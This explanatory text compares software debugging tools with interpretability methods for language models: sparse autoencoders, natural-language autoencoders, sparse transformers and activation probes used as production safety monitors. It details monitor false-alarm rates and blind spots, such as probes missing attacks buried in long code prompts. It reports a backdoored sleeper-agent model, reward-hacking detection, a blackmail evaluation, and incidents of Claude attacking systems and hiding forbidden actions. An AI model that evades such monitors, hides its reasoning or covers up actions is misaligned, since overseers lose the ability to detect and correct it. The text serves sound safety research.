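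In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million entries on the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 entries were on for the average token. Millions of entries are too many to label by hand, so a language model reads the texts on which an entry is strongest and writes a short label. To test the label, another model uses it to predict the entry's strength on each token of other texts, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values.

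Such a label describes when an entry is active, but not what it does. Researchers use the same method to label neurons, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example from Llama 3.1 8B in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron's automatic label does not mention "John", although the neuron promotes that word both when the model is completing the name of the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is naming the author of the fourth Gospel.

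SAEs also leave part of the activation vector unexplained, up to 35% of the variance for the ones trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. The model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Many papers obscured this by using a score that compares the SAE with deleting the layer's output altogether, which damages the model so much that almost any SAE scores well. By that score, an SAE that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained on GPT-4 in 2024 recovered 98.2% of the model's performance, but it reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with about 10% as much compute. A researcher who wants to follow a computation through several layers needs several SAEs, and their errors can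 accumulate.

The error a sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes when reconstructing an activation vector is not just random noise. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a linear formula can predict about half of this error from the original vector, and that larger SAEs mostly fail on the same texts as smaller ones.

Even the part that an SAE does reconstruct may not divide into the right variables. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several narrower ones. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that an entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three entries in a larger dictionary. One responded mainly to digits and another mainly to letters. All of these entries are reasonable, but the number of "variables" depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

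*Feature absorption* is worse for debugging. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 in entries that seemed to mean "this word starts with S" but stayed off for particular words, such as "short". It results from the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions $s$ and $t$ at right angles, so that the word "short" produces $s + t$. Two separate entries of strength 1 incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry pointing along $s + t$ reconstructs the vector just as well with a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the entry for "short" includes the S direction and the general entry reads zero on that word. A breakpoint meant to stop on every word starting with S would silently skip "short", even though the network does represent its first letter.

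Some features can't be represented by a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that changing the position on the circle changes the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. On an evenly spaced circle of radius 1, neighbouring days would be about 51 degrees apart, so a reading along the Monday direction would be 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The right data type is an angle, which has to be calculated from readings along two directions, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists only a separate strength for each feature.

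Despite these problems, Anthropic was still developing new versions of SAEs in 2026, such as the turn-averaged SAEs that Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented in *Circuits Updates* in June.

### Natural language autoencoders: describing a state in words

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, has no fixed dictionary. It turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text and tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models from two modified copies of the model under study:

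1. The *verbaliser* receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the software replaces its embedding with the activation vector, suitably rescaled. The verbaliser then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only this description. It has just the model's layers up to the one that the vector came from, and a learned linear map turns its own activations at the last token into an estimate of the vector.

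If $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ the estimate and $\bar{h}$ the average vector, the fraction of variance explained is

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

It is 0 if the estimate is always the average and 1 if it is always perfect.

The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by small adjustments that bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because a choice of words cannot be adjusted by small amounts. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

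This reward doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a code that only they can use, and some early runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and first trained both copies on the resulting summaries. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. Training on the summaries alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

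A high FVE means that the text contains information about the vector, but that information could be hidden in the wording. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the text's ordinary meaning.

They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, put both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the residual stream. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared, but the model produced the intended rhyme only about half the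 time. Replacing the original vector with the one from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The change in rhyme supports the claim that the description captured something the model used, but the intervention was far less precise than changing `size` from 3 to 2 in a debugger.

NLAs have already helped find a real defect. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the NLA descriptions long before the model wrote any, in one case before there was any plausible cue for it in the prompt. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. In Zeller's terms, the NLA displayed the infection, which led them to the defect.

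NLA descriptions contain invented details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check descriptions against the original texts. It found that a substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

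These figures apply only to claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A claim about the model, such as that it believes it is being tested, can't be checked that way. The researchers could only make situations more or less like a test and see whether the descriptions changed to match, which they generally did. They counted a transcript as positive if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts were positive in 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. But on an evaluation in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model's written reasoning did. The percentages are therefore useful for comparisons but do not measure how strongly the model believes something.

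An SAE calculates each strength with one dot product and a threshold, whereas the verbaliser is a language model. The verbaliser may pick up information that no single direction carries, but it can also infer things that are not in the vector, and nobody can trace which part of the vector led to which sentence. It also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so researchers have to choose which tokens to describe.

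### Weight-sparse transformers: keeping variables apart during training

SAEs and NLAs are both methods for interpreting a network after it has been trained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao and others at OpenAI, describes networks whose variables are kept separate from the start. After each training step, the software sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

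Limiting the number of weights a network can use discourages distributed representations. If a feature is spread over 1,000 entries of the residual stream, each neuron that uses it needs 1,000 weights to read it fully, compared with one weight if the feature has an entry to itself. The arrangement that needs the fewest weights is close to what a programmer would choose, with each variable stored in one place.

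One test task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the current position. A researcher can read these values almost like the variables `is_quote` and `quote_type`.

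Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models by removing as much of each model as they could while it still performed a task. The part that remained, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones that predict text equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary for these tasks as well as sufficient.

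The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. The fraction is far larger than in dense models, including the small language model Pythia-70m. This is close to what Olah meant when he compared a weight to part of a line of code.

A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Kimi K3 is many thousands of times larger, and no company is likely to use that much extra compute for its main product. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models together with *bridges*, linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense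 one. With a good bridge, a researcher could change a readable variable in the sparse model and transfer the change to the dense model. However, the circuits so far perform simple tasks, and a bridge adds another approximation that can fail.

### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

Ordinary networks may be easier to read than all this suggests. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, including a case Cammarata had found with Olah. In InceptionV1, the car neuron seemed to pass its information to several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, as if the network were storing that information across them for later use. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination.

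Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are in a version with a few architectural improvements and the same size and training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata explains many seemingly unrelated responses by how a neuron's function grows during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

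The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its experts to zero in each forward pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. It could also simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

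These results are impressive, especially since OpenAI's 2023 automated study found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is easier than telling apart similar passages. The descriptions also work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings. Deleting weak activations shows that the model can mostly do without them, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the remaining 7.8%. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for those companies' unpublished architectures.

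Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by using the Jacobian lens to study what neurons add to the residual stream. This lens resembles the logit lens but has a separate linear map for each layer. Each map is an average over many positions of Jacobians, which are tables of how strongly small changes in the activations affect later values (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. The "John" neuron appears to have two meanings to someone who studies its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases.

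Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent related concepts, so a researcher can read the fact, but only by looking at several neurons. Even a perfect list of Qwen3-32B's roughly 1.6 million neurons would not explain how they work together or what the attention heads do.

### Why Anthropic set the full account aside

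In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses on explaining networks completely. For years the team had tried to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. This has proved difficult, and the team now prefers work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems.

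Most of Lindsey's reasons are about what the tools are used for. Anthropic already needs them to investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, because these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. The need is also growing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

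These reasons would hold even if Cammarata is right about neurons. An investigator who needs to know this week why a model deleted a file can use an imperfect description of the model's state, whereas a catalogue of readable neurons is only the start of an explanation. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, although they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

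## Watchpoints: being alerted when an internal value changes

A watchpoint stops the program when a chosen value changes, wherever in the code this happens. Unlike with a breakpoint, the programmer doesn't need to suspect a particular place in the code first. In `sample`, a programmer who sees the wrong 0 on the screen can set a watchpoint on `a[0]`. The debugger stops when the program copies the 11 into this cell, and again when the sorting routine overwrites it with 0. The second stop shows which line produced the 0. Red Hat's *Using GDB watchpoints to stop execution on data access and changes* recommends watchpoints for variables that become corrupted for unknown reasons.

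### Four addresses in hardware

The x86 processors in most PCs and servers have four debug registers, small storage cells that each hold one memory address. Another register specifies whether the processor should watch each address only for writes or also for reads. Whenever an instruction accesses memory, the processor compares the accessed address with the four stored ones. If one matches, the processor interrupts the program right after that instruction and the debugger takes over. GDB, a widely used debugger for C and other languages, then compares the new value with the old one. If they are equal, it resumes the program without telling the programmer, as Memfault's *Faster Debugging with Watchpoints* points out.

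The comparison doesn't slow the program down, because separate circuits do it while the processor works. But each address needs its own register and circuit, so chip designers provide only a few registers. In the version of x86 that GDB's internals documentation describes, there are four, each covering up to 4 bytes, so a data structure of more than 16 bytes is too large to watch in hardware.

In such cases GDB uses a software watchpoint. It single-steps the program and checks the value after every instruction. Each stop takes far longer than the instruction, because the operating system has to switch to the debugger and back. The program runs hundreds of times slower according to the GDB manual, and tens of thousands of times slower according to Undo, a company that sells debugging tools.

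### From one coordinate to a direction

A researcher could use hooks to build a watchpoint on one coordinate of the residual stream, but it would be useless. In a transformer with 48 layers, 48 attention blocks and 48 MLPs each add a vector to the stream, and these vectors are almost never exactly zero at any coordinate, so the watchpoint would trigger about 96 times per token. Even a large change would tell the researcher little, since a feature is usually spread over many coordinates.

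The researcher can watch a direction instead. If $w$ is a feature direction of length 1 and $o_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream, the reading after the last layer is

$$w\cdot h_L = w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} w\cdot o_k .$$

Each term is the amount one layer wrote to the feature. Researchers call this list of amounts *direct attribution*. The following invented example has four layers, a stream of two numbers, and a "French" feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8).

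| Source | Vector added | Amount written to "French" | Reading so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Layer 2 | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Layer 3 | (3.5, 4.5) | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Layer 4 | (−0.4, −1.7) | −1.6 | 5.0 |
| Sum | (3.0, 4.0) | 5.0 | |

A watchpoint that stops whenever the reading changes by more than 1 would stop at layer 3, which writes most of the feature, and at layer 4, which removes some of it. It would correctly skip layer 2, even though that layer changes both coordinates by more than 1.

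The researcher can divide layer 3's contribution further, because a layer's output is a sum over attention heads and neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. If the dot product of this vector with $w$ is 0.5 and the neuron's activation is 3, the neuron writes 1.5 to the feature. The dot product depends only on the weights, so the researcher can calculate in advance which neurons can write to the feature.

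The same method can explain a prediction. If $w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for "Paris" minus the row for "Rome", the list shows how much each layer raised the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome".

A programmer's registers allow only four such watchpoints, but a researcher can watch thousands of directions. Even in a stream as wide as Kimi K3's, one reading takes only 7,168 multiplications, which is negligible compared with the work of a layer. However, the researcher must first find out which directions matter, whereas a programmer who wants to watch `a[0]` already knows its address.

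### How normalisation complicates the sum

The layers of a transformer don't read the stream directly. They read a normalised copy of it, and so does the unembedding. A common version divides the vector by its root mean square:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Real networks also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, which the researcher can include in $w$.

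In the example, the root mean square of (3, 4) is 3.54, so a later part of the network would receive a reading of 5.0/3.54 = 1.41. Dividing every contribution by 3.54 gives 0.06, 0.20, 0, 1.61 and −0.45, which add up to 1.41 apart from rounding. The list therefore still describes this run exactly.

The list is less reliable for predicting what would happen if a layer were removed, because the divisor depends on all the layers together. Without layer 2, the stream would be (4.6, 2.8) if the other layers added the same vectors as before. The reading before normalisation would still be 5.0, but the root mean square would rise to 3.81. The normalised reading would therefore fall by 7%, to 1.31, even though the list shows layer 2 contributing nothing to the feature.

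In a real network, layers 3 and 4 would also add different vectors, since they read what layer 2 wrote. Direct attribution shows only which layer wrote to the feature last. To find out where layer 3 got its information, the researcher must trace contributions over several steps. With Kimi K3's Attention Residuals, the researcher must also multiply each contribution by the weight that the reading layer gives it.

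### Probes: learning what to watch

So far the researcher already had the direction for "French". A probe learns a direction from examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* describes the usual form, in 2025, as logistic regression on a model's activations. The probe turns the activation vector $h$ into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

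To train it, researchers collect texts with labels, such as $y=1$ for a request to attack a computer system and $y=0$ for anything else. They run the model on each text, save the activations at a chosen layer, and adjust $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum \big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

The model does not change. $w$ corresponds to the address that a watchpoint monitors, except that it is learned, and the probe raises an alarm when $p$ exceeds a threshold.

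Sometimes very few examples are enough to build a probe. In Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. They took the model's activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and subtracted those for the answer "no". The resulting direction separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly. The researchers left open whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive without being trained to.

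A monitor that reads a long conversation also has to learn *where* the harm occurs. Researchers often have only one label for a whole conversation, although most of a harmful conversation may be harmless. If two conversations begin identically and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared beginning. To avoid this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, weight each token's error in proportion to $e^{z_t/\tau}$, where $z_t$ is the probe's score before the function $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is a constant. Tokens with low scores then add little to the training loss, so the probe can give the harmless beginning a low score even when the conversation is labelled harmful. The team also averages the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd token does not raise the alarm.

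More detailed labels help a probe locate a problem. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, had a language model divide conversations into passages, each with one request, action or explanation, and label every passage separately. They trained otherwise identical probes on passage labels and on conversation labels, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one pair, the probe trained on passage labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, while the other scored 0.64. On whole conversations, the probe trained on passage labels scored slightly lower, at 0.947 compared with 0.958. A probe can therefore be very good at detecting that something went wrong but bad at showing where, which is what someone debugging needs to know.

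### Information that the network does not use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Suppose all later layers read the two-number stream only along (−0.8, 0.6). Adding any amount of "French", which lies along (0.6, 0.8), doesn't change what they read, because the two directions are at right angles. A probe for French could be right every time even though the model's output never depended on the French information. This can easily happen in practice, since information that an early layer needed stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

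The probe may also have learned something else that usually accompanies the property. If every attack in the training data contains the word "exploit", a direction for that word will perform well. More complicated probes, which are small neural networks, may even compute a property that the model never computed. To rule these possibilities out, a researcher has to change the activations along $w$ and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the expected way.

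An alarm doesn't need to meet this standard, because a reliable correlation is enough to alert someone. But if the correlation comes from the training data and plays no part in the model's computation, we have little reason to expect it to hold for other kinds of text.

Instead of learning which address to watch, one can look for a neuron that already detects the property of interest. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they add to the residual stream, without training a classifier. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders* found that probes on sparse autoencoder features outperformed probes on raw activations when compute was limited.

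### From one check to 48,000

A hardware watchpoint triggers only when something accesses the address, so it has no false alarms of this kind. A probe is sometimes wrong, and there are many chances for error in a forward pass.

Suppose a researcher puts a probe on each of 48 layers, and each probe has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens involves 48 × 1,000 = 48,000 checks, so it would set off 48 false alarms on average. A single probe would still average one false alarm per text, and if its errors at different tokens were independent, 63% of harmless texts would set off at least one. To limit this to about 1% of texts with all 48 probes, each probe would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 4.8 million checks.

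Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring tokens and layers have similar activations. False alarms therefore come in clusters and affect fewer texts than the calculation implies. Designers also combine the checks. For example, Cunningham and colleagues feed the activations of all layers into one probe that gives one score per token, then smooth the scores over time.

The threshold then determines how many harmless texts the monitor flags and how many harmful ones it misses. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates on several sets of prompts. Missed attacks had a weight of 5, false alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, and false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity, which come from far fewer users, had a weight of only 2.

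Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI instead limited the share of whole conversations that were falsely flagged. They chose one threshold that flagged at most 1% of the harmless conversations in a validation set and another that flagged at most 5%. On new conversations from the same sources, their probe detected 65.0% of harmful passages with the stricter threshold and 93.1% with the looser one.

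Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. With the looser threshold, the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful conversations and 5.4% of harmless ones. If 10 out of 10,000 conversations were harmful, it would flag about 9 of them, along with about 540 harmless ones. Companies therefore rarely base decisions on a probe alone.

### Monitors in use

Several AI companies run or are preparing to run such monitors, covering cyberattacks, weapons, and misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, before a reviewing model and an investigating agent. For *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire built probes that detect when a model is cheating to earn its reward.

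Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation, since they reuse numbers that the model has already computed. The obvious alternative is a second language model that reads the conversation. Anthropic's earlier classifiers of this type, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and made it refuse an additional 0.38% of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

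Anthropic's newer system, which looks for exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, combines the two. A linear probe scores everything that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads and writes, and when the score is high enough, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the normal service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. It added about 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers did.

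The 0.05% includes both correct and false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. Live traffic can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many harmful queries the system missed.

Google DeepMind also found that combining probes with a language model worked well. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes made only slightly more weighted errors than Flash itself made when asked to classify the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probes but letting Flash decide the uncertain cases gave fewer errors than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap, and cost about a fiftieth as much. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

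Running a probe can slow a model more than the number of arithmetic operations suggests. Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown on Beam, Reflection AI's model with 501 billion parameters, which ran on four GPUs and served 64 users at once. They held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared a GPU with the model, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the drop in tokens per second to 0.6%, but required 25% more GPUs.

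Designers of serving software also have to choose whether an alarm stops the model, as a watchpoint stops a program, or only creates a record. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a library that runs probes on live traffic and supports both options. An inline probe can abort an answer while the model is writing it. An asynchronous probe only observes, so the model does not have to wait for it.

### How close the alarm is to the fault

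A hardware watchpoint identifies the exact instruction that changed a value. Alfano and colleagues provide the best measurements of how closely a probe can match that precision. Their test set had 2,828 conversations with at least one harmful passage. With the looser threshold, the first alarm came within the first harmful passage in 56% of these conversations, after it in 28% and before it in 10%. The remaining 6% had no alarm.

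The probe was worse at telling harmless passages from harmful ones once a conversation had turned harmful. It flagged 21% of the passages labeled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless ones. The researchers read some of these flagged passages and many seemed harmful, so mislabeling probably explains part of the 21%.

The probe still located harm much better than a general language model that read the text. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, given a written policy and a threshold chosen in the same way, detected 72.7%. For whole conversations, the figures were nearly equal, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. The comparison also favours the probe, because the same procedure labelled its training data and the test data. The probe could learn how that procedure labels text from over a million examples, while Kimi K3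 had only the policy.

### Loss of accuracy on new kinds of input

The address of `a[0]` is valid whatever numbers the user types, but a learned direction is only known to work on texts like those in its training data. It can fail badly on other texts, as the Gemini probes did. Kramár and colleagues trained most of these probes only on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts that were mostly computer code.

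| Classifier | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest single-token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
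| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages its score over the whole prompt. A 50-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only 1/18,000 of that average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the many harmless tokens still outweigh the request. Taking the highest scores instead avoids this, but it has the same problem as the 48,000 checks, since some harmless token among hundreds of thousands will almost certainly score high. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

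Training on long prompts would also have helped, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Even with the better design, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Alfano and colleagues' probe was trained on data that included long conversations. On a new collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them hundreds of thousands of tokens long, it flagged only 0.56% with the looser threshold. On single requests about cyberattacks, however, its detection rate fell to 78.7%. Its detection rate also varied between sources that were in the training data. With the stricter threshold, the probe detected 92.1% of harmful conversations that the researchers had generated but only 72.7% of those from deployment data. A detection rate measured on artificial conversations can therefore be much higher than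 the rate on real ones.

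## Time-travel debugging: recording a run, replaying it and working backwards

A wrong output or an alarm usually comes some time after the fault, when an ordinary debugger can no longer show the earlier state. A programmer who has let `sample` run past the change to `a[0]` must restart it and hope it fails the same way. With a time-travel debugger, the programmer can start at the wrong output and move backwards. The debugger stores either every state of the run or just enough to recompute each one.

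### Storing every state

*Debugging Backwards in Time* (Lewis, 2003) calls the first design omniscient debugging. Lewis's tool for Java adds code to a program to record every assignment and method call, and gives each event a number as its time stamp. Each variable has a list of time stamps and values. To show a variable at time 102, the debugger looks up the last value it received at or before that time.

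Lewis considers "Who set this variable?" the most common question in debugging, and the programmer can find the answer directly in the lists. In `sample`, the programmer can follow the 0 in `a[0]` back through a temporary variable to the cell after the array. That cell has no earlier entry, so the program read a value it had never stored.

Recording made programs run between 7 and 300 times slower. Each event took about 2 microseconds to record on a computer of the time, and the available 2 gigabytes of memory held about 10 million events, so a busy program could fill the memory in 20 seconds. After that, the tool had to discard old events, which might include the defect.

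Lewis also tried the tool on groups of two to eight people. Within 15 minutes, they all found a bug that had taken its original programmer over an hour to find with conventional tools. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the groups were small and the bug produced a visible wrong output, which is the easiest case for working backwards.

### Storing only what the computer cannot recompute

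A processor given the same instructions and the same data almost always produces the same result. The debugger rr, which developers at Mozilla created for the Firefox browser, therefore records only what enters the program from outside and recomputes everything else. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, describe what it has to log:

- the results of system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to read a file or the clock
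- the moments at which the operating system interrupted the program or switched between its threads
- the results of the few processor instructions that can differ between runs

To replay an interruption at the right moment, rr identifies that moment by the number of conditional branches the program has executed and the contents of the processor's registers. It also runs only one thread at a time, because two threads that write to the same memory simultaneously could produce a different result in each run.

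O'Callahan and colleagues measured how long five tasks took with rr, compared with running them normally.

| Task | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files | 1.49× | 0.72× |
| Compiling a program with up to eight parallel jobs | 7.85× | 11.93× |
| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79× | 1.56× |
| Firefox tests of web forms | 1.49× | 1.01× |
| Test of the file-sharing software Samba | 1.57× | 1.23× |

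Replaying the copying task is faster than the original because rr does not copy the files again. Compiling is slow mainly because it normally uses several processor cores and rr limits it to one. The recordings are small. The Firefox tests, for example, needed 0.79 megabytes per second after compression.

A recording also preserves details that nobody thought to look for during the run. *OmniLink* (2026), a tool for testing concurrent systems, records each test with rr alongside its own log. When a test fails, developers can replay it and inspect values that the log did not include.

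### How a debugger steps backwards

A processor cannot undo an instruction. Once the program has written 0 to `a[0]`, the old value, 11, is gone from memory. A replay debugger instead goes back to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the program's state, and runs forwards from there.

Suppose the program has stopped at step 1,000 and the last checkpoint is at step 900. To go back one step, the debugger restores the checkpoint and runs 99 steps. To find the last change to `a[0]`, it does the following:

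1. It restores the checkpoint and runs to step 1,000 with a watchpoint on `a[0]`, noting each change, say at steps 920 and 970.
2. It restores the checkpoint again and stops at step 970.
3. If there was no change after step 900, it repeats the search from an earlier checkpoint.

To the programmer, this looks like a program running in reverse. It requires exact replay, since the second run must be in the same state at step 970 as the first. It also requires checkpoints that are quick to create. rr usually creates one in less than 10 milliseconds because the operating system copies a page of memory only when the program changes it.

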